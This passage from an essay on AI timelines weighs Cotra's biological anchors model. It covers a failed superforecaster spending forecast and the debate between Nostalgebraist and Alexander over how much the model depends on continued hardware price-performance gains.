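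The superforecasters' spending forecast had also failed before its first deadline. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had already cost more than $35 million, and GPT-4.5 cost about ten times that. The fall to 20 percent therefore comes mostly from a bad spending forecast and is weak evidence of what slower hardware progress would do. The superforecasters didn't accept the model either. When asked directly, they gave a median chance of 3.75 percent that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, while the model produced about 35 percent from their inputs.

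#### When hardware would matter more

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model reduced to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander answers that the assumption turned out not to matter much, because AI seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. He is right for dates in the next several years, since spending and algorithms have supplied most of the growth.

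Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger for later dates. Once spending reaches its ceiling in Cotra's model, price-performance supplies about half of the remaining growth in effective computation. It would supply more if algorithms could improve no further, which her model also allows for. The original forecast put half its probability after 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and an error in the doubling time affects that half most.
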